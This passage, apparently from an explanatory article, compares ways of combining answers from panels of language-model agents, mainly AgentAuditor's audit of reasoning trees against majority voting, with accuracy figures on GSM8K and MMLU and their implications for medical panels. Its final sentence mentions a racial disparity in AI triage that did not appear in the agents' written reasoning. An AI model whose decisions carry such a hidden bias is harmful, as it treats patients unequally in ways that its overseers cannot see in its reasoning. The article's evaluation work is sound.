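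Some restrictions on communication worked better in the same study. Having every agent write its own answer before reading any other raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. Under the voting rules, letting agents see one another's latest solutions but not converse raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When agents could share their reasoning but not their final answers, accuracy fell by 6.4 points and their answers became more alike. These results come from one small model on one test, but they suggest that preserving independent answers helps more than encouraging argument.

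The most developed remedy replaces the count of votes with an examination of the reasoning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, call their system AgentAuditor. It works in four steps:

1. It splits each agent's explanation into short steps.
2. It merges steps that mean the same thing, which produces a tree whose branches show where the agents part ways.
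3. At each fork, an auditor model reads the shared reasoning up to that point and the next few steps of each branch, and chooses the branch with the better support.
4. The answer at the end of the chosen path becomes the panel's answer.

In the breathless woman's case, the agents' reasoning might diverge where one attributes her symptoms to bereavement and another looks for a cause of swelling in only one calf. The auditor would compare those two steps, regardless of how many agents had taken each. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on earlier disagreements with known answers, so that it would not choose a branch just because more agents had taken it.

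They tested the system on panels of small models, mostly with mathematics problems. Across four kinds of panel and four tests, it was right about 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote. The table shows its results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the majority was right and when it was wrong.

| | Right when the majority is right | Right when only a minority is right |
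|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| A model that judges the full explanations | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| A model that reads them and solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

AgentAuditor chose the minority's answer in about two-thirds of the cases where the minority was correct, and overturned fewer than 3 in 100 correct majorities. Correct majorities are much more common, so even that small loss matters. At these rates, the system does better than a majority vote only if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities.

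Medical panels may not be far above that threshold. If the rates from GSM8K applied to the panels in Zhu and colleagues' audit, where a correct minority lost in about 5 per cent of cases, the system would correct a wrong answer in about 3 cases in 100 and replace a right answer with a wrong one in about 2. This is only an illustration, because clinical reasoning is harder to check than arithmetic and the audit's rates are uncertain. The gain over voting was also smaller on MMLU, the broad knowledge exam, at 1.0 to 2.1 points. On GSM8K, it was less than a point with the strongest model.

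Yang and colleagues note that the system can do little when all the agents reason alike or none finds the right answer. It also depends on the error appearing in the written reasoning, and the racial disparity in the triage experiment did not appear there.
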